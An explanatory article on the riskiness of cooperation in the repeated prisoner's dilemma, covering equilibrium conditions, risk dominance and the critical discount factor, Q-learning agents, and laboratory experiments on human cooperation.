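# The riskiness of cooperation among learning agents in repeated games

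## Repeated games and the agents that learn to play them

In game theory, the riskiness of cooperation is the danger a player faces in starting to cooperate with a partner who may not. It matters when two parties meet repeatedly, each can gain at the other's expense in any single meeting, and both would do better if neither did. David Hume gave the example of two farmers who could help with each other's harvest. An example from economics is two shops that could both keep their prices high, which would harm everyone else. Increasingly, the parties are programs that learned their behavior by trial and error, and researchers want to know when such programs end up cooperating.

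The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and each receives one of four payoffs.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 32, 40 or 48 | S = 12 |
| **Player defects** | T = 50 | P = 25 |

The payoffs come from a laboratory experiment with 266 students, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011). *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested learning algorithms on the same game. Only R, the reward for mutual cooperation, varies. At R = 32, mutual cooperation earns each player only 7 points a round more than mutual defection, and only 1 point more than taking turns at exploiting each other, which averages 31 points (50 one round, 12 the next). At R = 48, a player gains only 2 points by defecting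 on a cooperator.

In a single round, a player gets more by defecting whether the partner cooperates (50 instead of R) or defects (25 instead of 12). So both defect and get 25 each, though each would get R if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

### Repetition, strategies and equilibrium

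In theory, repeating the game a known number of times does not help cooperation. Both players defect in the last round because their choices cannot affect later play. They then have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. This argument requires a last round that both players can foresee. There is none if the game continues after every round with probability δ, the discount factor. The expected length is then 1/(1−δ) rounds, which is two rounds at δ = 0.5, four at 0.75 and twenty at 0.95. δ can also represent impatience, with a point in the next round worth δ of a point now, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that the mathematics hardly changes. Under either interpretation, a payoff of R in every round has a total value of R/(1−δ), which is 160 when R = 40 and δ = 0.75.

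A strategy in a repeated game specifies a move for every possible history, including histories that the strategy itself would never produce. The five strategies below depend on nothing earlier than the previous round. The player's own move comes first in each column heading, so CD means that the player cooperated and the partner defected.

| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
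| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | D | D | C |
| Win-shift-lose-shift | D | D | D | C |

Grim trigger, tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift all start by cooperating. Textbook grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects forever. The one-round version in the table normally behaves the same way, because each round of defection triggers the next. The two versions differ only if both players cooperate by accident in the same round, after which the one-round version resumes cooperating. Win-stay-lose-shift, which cooperates whenever the two players made the same move in the previous round, punishes a defection for one round and then returns to cooperating. Two players using win-shift-lose-shift alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

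Nash equilibrium also applies to whole strategies, but in a repeated game it allows threats that no player would want to carry out. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have R = 40 and δ = 0.75, and one defects once. The other is now due to retaliate. If it does, the two will take turns exploiting each other forever, and the retaliator's total from that point will be about 135. If it keeps cooperating instead, its total will be 160. Subgame perfection more strictly requires that the strategies remain best replies to each other after every possible history, and tit-for-tat fails this test except at knife-edge parameter values. Always defect passes at any δ, since a player who faces permanent defection can do no better than defect.

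### The minimum discount factor

Grim trigger passes too, provided the players care enough about the future. John Nash had already noticed this in the early 1950s, in comments on the first prisoner's dilemma experiment. The derivation takes a few lines. Against a grim-trigger partner, a player who keeps cooperating earns R in every round. A player who defects earns T once and P ever after. Cooperating is at least as good when

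R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ).

Multiplying through by 1−δ gives R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

The numerator is the one-time gain from defecting. With the running example's payoffs, the minimum is 18/25 = 0.72 for R = 32, 10/25 = 0.40 for R = 40 and 2/25 = 0.08 for R = 48. Delaying the defection does not change the calculation, because the player faces the same choice after every round of mutual cooperation. Once someone has defected, both players expect the other to defect forever, so defecting is their best reply.

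No strategy can sustain constant mutual cooperation at a lower δ than this, since permanent defection is the harshest punishment available. Strategies with milder punishments may require a higher δ. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, checked all sixteen strategies with one round of memory and found that only always defect, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift are best replies to themselves from every state over a range of discount factors. For win-stay-lose-shift the threshold is (T−R)/(R−P). Tit-for-tat can still be a Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker condition, if δ is at least the larger of (T−R)/(T−P) and (T−R)/(R−S).

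| Lowest δ for equilibrium | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | none | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Tit-for-tat (Nash only) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The "none" contradicts Kasberger and colleagues, who describe win-stay-lose-shift as an equilibrium at R = 32 and δ = 0.95. A player who defects on a win-stay-lose-shift partner gains 18 points immediately and loses only 7 in the single round of punishment that follows, so the punishment does not deter defection, however patient the player is.

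The grim-trigger condition does not depend on S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. Whether S is 12 or minus 1,000, the minimum for R = 40 is 0.40. The derivation assumes that the player knows the partner is playing grim trigger and decides only whether to betray it, so the player never cooperates with a defector. S matters to a player who is unsure of the partner's strategy, and measures such as risk dominance and the belief threshold take it into account.

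### Two equilibria and no rule for choosing

Above the minimum discount factor, permanent cooperation and permanent defection are both equilibria. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, permanent cooperation gives each player a total discounted payoff of 160, and permanent defection gives 100. A player should cooperate if it expects its opponent to play grim trigger and defect if it expects its opponent to always defect, but the equilibrium conditions don't determine which expectation is right.

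These are not the only two equilibria. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, practically any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than permanent mutual defection is the outcome of some equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, therefore concludes that it is almost uninformative to report that two learning agents "reached an equilibrium" of this game without specifying which one. Economists have often avoided this problem by assuming that players will find an equilibrium that is best for them jointly. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, reviewed the laboratory evidence and rejected that assumption, at least for people.

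### A learner with one round of memory

Learning agents start with no expectations about grim trigger or anything else. Q-learning, the rule that most of this literature uses, learns estimates from experience without a model of the game or the partner. A Q-learner with one round of memory distinguishes four states, CC, CD, DC and DD, based on what happened in the previous round. It can cooperate or defect in each state, so a table of eight numbers holds everything it has learned. The entry Q(s, a) is its current estimate of the total discounted payoff from taking action a in state s and then always choosing the action that looks best. The agent prefers the action with the higher entry in each state, and these four preferred actions make up one of the sixteen strategies. Garrido-Merchán points out that mutual defection is the only equilibrium for agents that cannot condition on the past.

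After each round the agent changes one entry, the one for the state it was in and the action it took:

new Q(s, a) = (1−α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [payoff + δ × highest Q in the next state].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The discount factor is the weight on the next state's value, so a Q-learner's game never has to end. To explore, the agent picks a move at random with a small probability ε. If it always took its preferred action, it would learn little about the alternatives.

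Suppose R = 40, δ = 0.75 and α = 0.15, the baseline learning rate of Kasberger and colleagues. Both players cooperated last round, and the learner's table has 150 for cooperating in state CC and 140 for defecting. The learner now explores by defecting. The partner cooperates, so the learner's payoff is 50 and the next state is DC, where the higher of its two entries is, say, 110. The term in brackets is 50 + 0.75 × 110 = 132.5. The new entry for defecting in CC is 0.85 × 140 + 0.15 × 132.5, or about 138.9. The other seven entries do not change.

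The estimate fell because the next state was poor, even though the learner had just collected the highest payoff in the game. If the partner always plays grim trigger, the correct values in state CC are 160 for cooperating and 125 for defecting, and the table will approach them with enough varied experience. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning converges to the correct values with probability 1 in any fixed environment of this kind, under two main conditions. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

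Even a partner that never changes can break the first condition. Usui and Ueda paired a Q-learner with a fixed grim-trigger partner in a game where cooperation required a discount factor δ of at least 0.4. They set the learner's δ to 0.2, so it should have learned to defect, but it learned to cooperate. Its first defection permanently ended mutual cooperation, so the Q-value for defecting in state CC was updated only once and stayed far too low. When they made the partner err on 1% of its moves, mutual cooperation could resume after a defection, the Q-value received more updates, and the Q-learner correctly learned to defect.

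When the partner also learns, there are no longer any fixed values to find. Suppose the partner in the worked example switches from grim trigger to always defect. In state CC, the correct value of cooperating drops from 160 to 87 and that of defecting from 125 to 100. Defecting is now the better action, but the learner's table still holds estimates learned against grim trigger. As the learner updates them, its own behaviour changes, which shifts the values that the partner is trying to estimate. Each agent is part of the other's environment, so neither has the fixed environment that the 1992 proof requires. A different learning rule would not restore the guarantee for all games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that no single algorithm is both rational (it finds a best reply to a partner whose strategy is fixed) and convergent in general games.

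Two Q-learners may still settle on fixed strategies, and whether they do depends a good deal on exploration. Kasberger and colleagues let ε decay towards zero and end training once neither agent has changed its strategy for a hundred million rounds, or after a billion rounds at most. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, keep both ε and α constant, on the grounds that an algorithm in real use has to keep adapting. Their pairs of agents never stop moving among the 256 possible combinations of strategies, so the relevant measure is the share of time they spend in the cooperative ones.

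## Measuring the riskiness of a cooperative equilibrium

To predict whether players will settle on permanent cooperation or permanent defection, game theorists began with the stag hunt, a simpler game that also has two equilibria but is played only once.

### Risk dominance in the stag hunt

Two hunters each decide whether to hunt a stag, which they can catch only together, or a hare, which either can catch alone. The table shows the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

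| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player hunts stag** | 9 | 0 |
| **Player hunts hare** | 8 | 7 |

If both players hunt stag, one who switches alone gets 8 instead of 9. If both hunt hare, one who switches alone gets 0 instead of 7. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria. The stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives both players more, but a player who hunts stag gets nothing if the other hunts hare.

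John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way to weigh that danger in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. For each equilibrium, they multiply the losses that the two players would each incur by being the only one to deviate. This Nash product is 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 7 × 7 = 49 for hare. The equilibrium with the larger product, here hare, risk-dominates the other. In a symmetric game with two strategies, the risk-dominant strategy is the one that does better against a partner who is equally likely to play either. Against such a partner, hunting hare earns 7.5 on average and hunting stag 4.5. A player should hunt stag only if the probability that the partner does so is at least 7/8.

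The two criteria conflict in this game, and Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, which selects the stag. *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* (Blonski and Spagnolo, 2015) reports that the two did not really agree on this point and that Harsanyi later reversed this priority. *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (Harsanyi, 1995) measures the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy, uses these incentives to estimate each equilibrium's probability, and selects the most probable one.

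The order of priority matters for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Whenever permanent cooperation is an equilibrium, it gives both players more than permanent defection. The 1988 ranking would therefore always select it, and S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, would never affect the result.

### From the repeated game to two strategies

Blonski and Spagnolo wanted a measure that depends on S. In an earlier version of the paper, they complained that standard models of cartels and long-term business relationships leave out what a party gets when the other side cheats (Spagnolo and Blonski, 2003). To include it, they reduce the repeated game to a choice between one cooperative strategy and always defect. With grim trigger as the cooperative strategy, R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the total discounted payoffs are as follows.

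| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays grim trigger** | 160 | 87 |
| **Player always defects** | 125 | 100 |

This is a stag hunt. A repeated prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, T = 10/3, P = 7/3, S = −14/3 and δ = 2/3 also gives the textbook stag hunt payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 0.

Two differences in the table carry all the information needed. The first, u, is what a player loses by abandoning cooperation while the partner cooperates, here 160 − 125 = 35. In general,

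u = R/(1−δ) − T − δP/(1−δ) = δ(R−P)/(1−δ) − (T−R).

In the second form, the 35 is the 45-point advantage of cooperation over defection from the next round onwards, minus the 10 points the player gives up now.

The other difference, v, is what a player loses by cooperating while the partner defects. A player using grim trigger does this only in the first round, so v = P − S = 13.

Now suppose the player thinks the partner will play grim trigger with probability p. Cooperating gains u with probability p and loses v with probability 1−p, so it pays if pu ≥ (1−p)v, which means

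p ≥ v/(u+v).

This is the belief threshold, which is 13/48, or about 27%, in the example. A player who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that their partner is cooperative should therefore start by cooperating. Experimental economists call this threshold the size of the basin of attraction of always defect, or sizeBAD. This basin is a range of beliefs, and a learning process may have a basin of a different size.

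Cooperation risk-dominates always defect when the threshold is below one half, or equivalently when u exceeds v. Setting u ≥ v and multiplying through by 1−δ gives

R − (1−δ)T − δP ≥ (1−δ)(P−S),

and collecting the terms in δ gives the critical discount factor,

δ* = (T−R+P−S)/(T−S).

For R = 40, this threshold is 23/38, or about 0.61. Blonski and Spagnolo's measure of riskiness is zero at the threshold. Below it, cooperation is risky even if it is an equilibrium.

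| Belief threshold for grim trigger | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.5 | not an equilibrium | 72% | 38% |
| δ = 0.75 | 81% | 27% | 16% |
| δ = 0.9 | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Critical discount factor δ* | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

At R = 32 and δ = 0.75, grim trigger is an equilibrium, but a player would have to be about 81% sure that the partner will also play it to prefer it to always defecting. This is because it earns only 3 points more than always defecting if the partner plays grim trigger too, and 13 points less if the partner always defects. δ* also depends strongly on S. Lowering S from 12 to −1,000 in the game with R = 40 raises δ* from 0.61 to 0.99.

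### In what sense always defect is safe

Blonski and Spagnolo describe always defect as the "uniquely safe" equilibrium. It is safe because a player who always defects gets at least P in every round, whatever the partner does. In the running example, this adds up to at least 100, while grim trigger guarantees only 87.

Always defect is the only strategy that never exposes a player to S, but it is not the only one that guarantees a total of at least 100. A player who defects in the first round and then copies the partner's last move has the same guarantee. This player can lose 13 points to a defecting partner only after gaining 25 by defecting against that partner in an earlier round, so the total cannot fall below 100.

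A high guaranteed payoff is also only one kind of safety. Another is a small loss from guessing wrong about one's partner. Always defect has the highest guaranteed payoff, but at R = 40 and δ = 0.75 it forgoes 35 points against a grim-trigger partner, while grim trigger loses only 13 against a partner who always defects. Grim trigger is therefore the safer choice for someone who wants to limit the loss from guessing wrong between these two partners. δ* is the discount factor at which the two possible losses are equal, so risk dominance measures this second kind of safety, even though always defect is chosen for the comparison because of its guaranteed payoff.

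### Five axioms that give the same threshold

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived δ* by another route. They stated conditions that any rule for predicting cooperation ought to satisfy and showed that only one rule satisfies them all. The conditions concern the payoffs and the discount factor and do not mention strategies. In the restatement by Breitmoser (2012), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, there are five:

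1. **Scale.** Adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change the prediction.
2. **Patience.** For given payoffs there is a single threshold, and players are likely to cooperate if δ is above it.
3. **Limits.** As S falls towards minus infinity, the threshold rises to 1. As S rises towards P, so that cooperating alone costs nothing, the threshold approaches the minimum discount factor.
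4. **Separate incentives.** The prediction depends on a sum with one term each for R−P (the long-run gain from cooperation), T−R (the temptation to defect) and P−S (the loss from cooperating alone).
5. **Equal weights.** The temptation and the loss count equally in that sum.

The game with R = 48 illustrates how the conditions determine δ*. The temptation is 2 points and the loss from cooperating alone is 13. If the two count equally, the prediction should be the same for a game in which the temptation is 15 and the loss is practically zero, which means T = 63 and S just below 25. Under the condition on limits, the threshold for this second game is its minimum discount factor, (63−48)/(63−25) = 15/38, or 0.39, which is also δ* for the original game.

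Breitmoser points out that the minimum discount factor violates equal weights. It also violates the condition on limits, because it does not depend on S, however low S falls.

Two separate derivations of one formula might seem to be strong support for it, but they share their most debatable assumption. Written out in terms of the three incentives, the condition for a player with belief p to cooperate is

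pδ(R−P)/(1−δ) ≥ p(T−R) + (1−p)(P−S).

If a player believes the partner will cooperate with probability p, the temptation to defect has weight p, because it arises only when the partner cooperates, and the loss from cooperating alone has weight 1−p. Requiring equal weights therefore assumes that the player thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect (p = 1/2).

Neither derivation gives the strategies that players who follow the threshold would use in the game. A revised version of the same paper (Breitmoser, 2013) links δ* to the existence of "Semi-Grim" equilibria, in which players are most likely to cooperate after mutual cooperation and least likely after mutual defection. After a round in which only one player cooperated, both cooperate with the same intermediate probability. These equilibria are "belief-free", meaning that each player is always indifferent between cooperating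 and defecting, so it does not matter if someone misremembers the last round.

It takes only a few steps to see why such equilibria need a discount factor of at least δ*. Take R = 40 again.

- If the partner is cooperating this round, a player gives up T−R = 10 points by cooperating too. To be indifferent, the player must get those points back through a higher chance that the partner cooperates next round.
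- If the partner is defecting, cooperating costs P−S = 13 points, which the player must get back in the same way.
- Defecting on a cooperator and cooperating with a defector lead to the same future, since the partner treats the two outcomes alike. They differ only in this round's payoff, so a partner's cooperation is worth T−S = 38 points more than its defection. Next round's cooperation is worth 38δ today.
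- The partner must therefore be more likely to cooperate after mutual cooperation than after mutual defection, by (10+13)/(38δ). Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so δ must be at least 23/38.

At δ = 0.75, for example, one strategy in the family cooperates 100% of the time after mutual cooperation, 65% after a mixed round and 19% after mutual defection. Players randomise, so cooperators regularly meet defectors, which is why S matters here but not for grim trigger. The theory gets one prediction wrong. Breitmoser singled out the member of the family that also survives small random disturbances to payoffs. In that equilibrium, cooperation after mutual cooperation becomes less likely as δ rises, but it became more likely in the experiments Breitmoser reanalysed.

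### Why only two strategies

A repeated game has infinitely many strategies, so comparing only two of them needs some justification. Harsanyi and Selten's definition of risk dominance for larger games has two stages.

The first stage produces a starting belief, the "bicentric prior". A player does not know how likely the partner thinks the player is to cooperate, so the player treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally probable. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, the partner will cooperate if that value is above 27%, so the player puts the probability that the partner cooperates at 73%. This is above the 27% that the player needs, so cooperation is the better reply.

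The second stage, the "tracing procedure", adjusts the players' beliefs until they form an equilibrium. It starts with an artificial game in which each player replies only to the prior, then gradually changes that game into the real one, following an equilibrium as it does so. In a finite game there is almost always a single continuous path, and it leads to one of the two equilibria under comparison. This requires equilibria to be isolated from one another, which they are not in an infinitely repeated game. Blonski and Spagnolo, who credit the game theorist Klaus Ritzberger with the point, explain that the path may then not be unique or even exist. No one had found a generalisation when they wrote.

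They therefore compare the two strategies directly. In finite games this shortcut can give a different answer from the full procedure, because the best reply to the prior may be a third strategy. Blonski and Spagnolo argue that no third strategy does better here. Against a cooperative partner, every cooperative strategy earns R in every round. Against a partner who always defects, no cooperative strategy does better than grim trigger, which loses P−S once and then stops cooperating. So a player who is unsure which of the two partners it faces should use either grim trigger or always defect. Dal Bó and Fréchette rely on the same result in their experiment, namely that if any cooperative strategy risk-dominates always defect, grim trigger does.

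The argument is sound when the cooperative partner also plays grim trigger, because one defection then ends cooperation for good and a player has to decide at the outset whether to cooperate. But a more forgiving partner gives the player another option. Suppose the partner plays either tit-for-tat or always defect, and the player defects in the first round to see what the partner does. If the partner also defected, the player keeps defecting and has lost nothing, with a total of 100. If the partner cooperated, the player cooperates from then on, accepts one round of retaliation and returns to mutual cooperation, for a total of 50 + 9 + 90 = 149. Against this second partner, cooperating from the start would have earned 160 and always defecting 125.

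With this option available, the relevant alternative to cooperating immediately is waiting a round rather than always defecting. Waiting earns 11 points less than cooperating immediately against tit-for-tat and 13 more against a defector. Cooperating immediately is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a tit-for-tat partner is at least 13/24, or 54%, twice the threshold in the two-strategy comparison. If both players wait, each sees the other defect and neither ever cooperates.

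### What forgiveness costs

Grim trigger is the least risky cooperative strategy, but it is fragile because a single defection ends cooperation permanently. Players might prefer a more forgiving strategy. Blonski and Spagnolo's theory predicts that they can be more forgiving when cooperation is less risky.

A strategy can be somewhat forgiving without making cooperation riskier, at least in the two-strategy comparison. Against always defect, tit-for-tat cooperates once and then defects for ever, just as grim trigger does, so the partner gets T once and then P for ever from either strategy. The values of u and v are therefore the same for both, and so is the belief threshold. Tit-for-tat forgives only after the partner cooperates again, which a partner who always defects never does. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that Roger Myerson made a similar comparison between tit-for-tat and always defect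 in 1991, and showed that the range of beliefs that favour always defect shrinks to nothing as players become extremely patient.

Win-stay-lose-shift, by contrast, returns to cooperation after a round of mutual defection even if the other player has not cooperated first. This makes its equilibrium condition stricter, δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−P), because a defector gains T−R immediately and loses only R−P one round later.

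The belief threshold rises much more. A partner who always defects exploits win-stay-lose-shift in every other round, so the loss from cooperating alone recurs and v rises from P−S to (P−S)/(1−δ²). Meanwhile, u falls because always defecting against a partner who plays win-stay-lose-shift yields T, P, T, P, …, which is nearly as good as cooperating.

| R = 40, δ = 0.9 | Loss from leaving cooperation (u) | Loss from cooperating alone (v) | Belief threshold |
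|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 125 | 13 | 9% |
| Tit-for-tat | 125 | 13 | 9% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 18.4 | 68.4 | 79% |

More patience hardly helps. The threshold for win-stay-lose-shift simplifies to

(P−S) / [P−S + R(1+δ) − T − δP],

which falls only to 72% as δ approaches 1. At R = 40, then, win-stay-lose-shift never risk-dominates always defect, although it is an equilibrium for any δ above 0.67. At R = 48 it does so once δ reaches 15/23, or about 0.65.

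All of this assumes that players carry out their moves without error. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2022) studied games in which a move is sometimes switched to its opposite. In these games, forgiveness can make cooperation less risky. They proposed a strategy called Payback. After one player defects on the other, the offender cooperates while the injured player defects, which compensates the injured player. Both then return to cooperation. In one of the games, cooperating gives the partner twice what the cooperator gives up, one move in eight is switched, and δ is 0.875. The belief threshold there is 40% for Payback, 52% for tit-for-tat and 57% for grim trigger.

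Errors change the ranking because they make cooperation less valuable to two players who both intend to cooperate. Two grim-trigger players soon set off permanent punishment by accident, and their expected total payoff in this game is about half that of two Payback players. The two strategies have equal thresholds without errors, but Bigoni and colleagues proved that, in the class of games they studied, Payback has the lower threshold at every positive error rate below one half. A learning agent that explores also makes unintended moves, so the error-free ranking may not apply to it.

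### Risk after a defection, and between unequal players

The comparison so far applies to the start of the game. Blonski and Spagnolo also ask whether cooperation becomes risky later, and call an equilibrium "risk perfect" if it is not risky in any subgame, meaning after any possible history. This extends the idea of subgame perfection, which requires best replies in every subgame, to risk.

Grim trigger passes whenever δ is at least δ*. After uninterrupted cooperation the players face the same choice as at the start, and after a defection they both defect for ever, which is the safe equilibrium. Strategies that require an offender to make amends are harder to judge. For example, at R = 40 and δ = 0.75, without errors, Payback's belief threshold at the start of the game is 27%, the same as grim trigger's. A player who has just defected is supposed to cooperate while the partner retaliates,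 and then to cooperate again. If the partner has in fact stopped cooperating for good, the player earns S for two rounds instead of one. The offender's loss from cooperating alone rises from 13 to about 23, and the threshold rises to 42%.

At that point the two players are also in different positions, so a single threshold no longer describes the game. The same is true when players differ in payoffs or patience. Blonski and Spagnolo handle such cases by comparing Nash products. Always defect risk-dominates cooperation if v₁v₂ > u₁u₂, where the subscripts denote the players. Equivalently, cooperation is risky if the two players' belief thresholds add up to more than 100%.

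Suppose R = 40, and one player has a discount factor of 0.75 while the other has 0.5. Their thresholds are 27.1% and 72.2%, which sum to 99.3%, so cooperation just passes. It would clearly fail if both players had a discount factor of 0.5. The patient player's stronger incentive makes up for the impatient player's weaker one, because the impatient player can expect the patient one to cooperate. For a similar reason, the retaliation phase of Payback passes the test despite the offender's higher threshold. The injured player is supposed to defect until the offender cooperates, and so loses nothing by following the strategy if the offender never does.

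This calculation ignores that a patient and an impatient player can trade over time, with the impatient player taking larger payoffs early and the patient player taking them later. Both may do better this way than under constant mutual cooperation. Blonski and Spagnolo acknowledge that, in that case, constant cooperation is no longer the obvious equilibrium to compare with always defect.

### The 50-50 belief and talk before play

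Once the two strategies are fixed, the belief threshold depends only on the payoffs. Using it to classify cooperation as risky or not requires a cut-off, and the choice of one half is debatable. The usual justification is that a player with no information should treat the possibilities as equally likely, but the resulting probability of a cooperative partner depends on which strategies the player lists. It is one half if the player considers only grim trigger and always defect, and rises to two thirds if the player adds tit-for-tat. The bicentric prior avoids this problem by placing a uniform distribution over the partner's beliefs, though uniformity is also an assumption.

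Morris, Rob and Shin (1995) developed a more flexible approach in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's strategy is a best reply whenever the partner plays its part with probability at least p. In the two-strategy game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, mutual grim trigger is p-dominant for any p of 27% or more. Morris, Rob and Shin showed that when players lack common knowledge of the game, an equilibrium that is p-dominant for a low enough p is the only possible outcome. How low p must be depends on what the players know about each other's information. The result also covers games with many actions. On this view, the lowest p for which an equilibrium is p-dominant is more informative than whether that p is above or below 50%.

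*A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation*, a paper on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, makes the related criticism that economists have seldom formally modelled this kind of risk as part of a player's own reasoning about the costs and benefits of cooperating. The belief threshold specifies how confident a player needs to be, but not how confident the player is or why.

Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that letting players talk first may not solve the problem, using the same stag hunt with payoffs 9, 8, 7 and 0. A player who intends to hunt hare gets 8 if the partner hunts stag and 7 otherwise. Such a player wants the partner to hunt stag and will promise to do the same, so the partner learns nothing about the player's intentions from the promise. The argument is stronger in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, a player who plans to defect for ever gets 125 if the partner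 believes a promise to cooperate and 100 if not.

Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, takes a middle position, in which talk makes players more confident but not certain. Instead of fixing p at one half, Andres leaves it open and solves for the discount factor at which cooperation starts to pay:

δ ≥ [p(T−R) + (1−p)(P−S)] / [p(T−P) + (1−p)(P−S)].

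This equals δ* when p is one half and the minimum discount factor when p is 1. For R = 40, a player who is 90% sure the partner will cooperate should cooperate if δ is at least 0.43, compared with 0.61 without talk and 0.40 with complete certainty. Even at 90%, a very low S can still strongly deter cooperation. If S were −1,000, the required δ would be 0.89. Andres's laboratory subjects became more confident in their partners when they could talk, but the model assumes this increase and does not explain why anyone should believe a promise that a defector would also make.

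## What the measure predicts when people play

The belief threshold depends on S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, but the minimum discount factor does not. By changing only S, an experimenter can therefore find out which of the two better predicts what people do.

### Changing only the cost of cooperating alone

Spagnolo and colleagues ran this test in the 2011 paper that derived δ* from five axioms. Each subject played under more than one set of payoffs. Where the minimum discount factor and δ* gave different predictions, cooperation changed as δ* predicted, with people cooperating less when S was lower.

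More than a decade later, Andres (2023) tried to replicate this result with 132 students in Potsdam, noting in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that nobody had set out to do so before. The payoffs were T = 100, R = 90, P = 80 and S = either 70 or 0, with δ = 0.75. Each student played five matches (complete repeated games), each with a new partner. In half of the treatments, partners could chat for a minute before each match.

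| | S = 70 | S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum discount factor | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Critical discount factor δ* | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Belief threshold | 33% | 80% |
| Without chat: average belief that the partner will cooperate, last match | 41% | 16% |
| Without chat: first-round cooperation, all matches | 51% | 22% |
| With chat: average belief, last match | 82% | 69% |
| With chat: first-round cooperation, all matches | 97% | 78% |

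Without chat, cooperation was less than half as common at S = 0 as at S = 70. In the first match, the rates were 36% at S = 0 and 53% at S = 70, a difference that was not statistically significant. By the fifth match, they were 19% and 53%. The students' beliefs also ended up where the theory requires, far below the threshold at S = 0 and above it at S = 70.

Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment, the source of the running example's payoffs, varied R and δ instead. It used three values of R and two of δ (0.5 and 0.75), giving six games. Cooperation is an equilibrium in five of them and risk-dominates "always defect" in three. The results only partly supported risk dominance as a predictor. Cooperation could prevail among experienced players, but only under stricter conditions than equilibrium or even risk dominance.

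Dal Bó and Fréchette later pooled data from fifteen studies for their survey. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, added newer experiments, for a total of 161 sessions and 2,612 participants. People cooperated in 10.5% of all choices when δ was below the minimum discount factor, 18.6% when it was between the minimum and δ*, and 53.6% when it was above δ*. Most of the increase therefore comes at δ*, and the cooperation rate when cooperation is a risky equilibrium is much closer to the rate when it is not an equilibrium than to the rate above δ*.

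These averages make the change at δ* look more abrupt than it is. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) fits a curve to the survey's data on experienced players. Predicted first-round cooperation is 84% at a belief threshold of 4%, 50% at a threshold of 33% and 24% at a threshold of 69%. The curve falls steadily until the threshold reaches one half and changes little after that. So when the threshold is just under one half, fewer than half of players are predicted to cooperate, though more would if the threshold fell further.

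### More than one partner

With several partners, a player also has to consider how their choices are related. Suppose four people play, and cooperation works only if all of them cooperate. At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, a player needs to be 27% sure that all three others will start by cooperating. If the player thinks the three will all do the same thing, 27% confidence in any one of them is enough. If the player thinks they choose independently, each must cooperate with a probability whose cube is 27%, which is about 65%. In general, for N players with independent choices, the threshold is

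p ≥ [v/(u+v)]^(1/(N−1)),

where v/(u+v) is the two-player threshold.

Boczoń and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two versions. A player who cooperated got $20 if everyone else did too, and mutual defection paid $11. The temptation to defect and the loss from cooperating alone were equal, either $9 or $1. Groups had two, four or ten members, and δ was 0.75. The 252 students played 20 matches each, and learned only whether all the others in their group had cooperated. The cooperation rates below come from the last five matches.

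| Group size and temptation | Threshold, correlated beliefs | Threshold, independent beliefs | First-round cooperation | Later cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players, $9 | 33% | 33% | 50% | 45% |
| 4 players, $9 | 33% | 69% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 players, $1 | 4% | 33% | 79% | 41% |
| 10 players, $1 | 4% | 69% | 36% | 19% |

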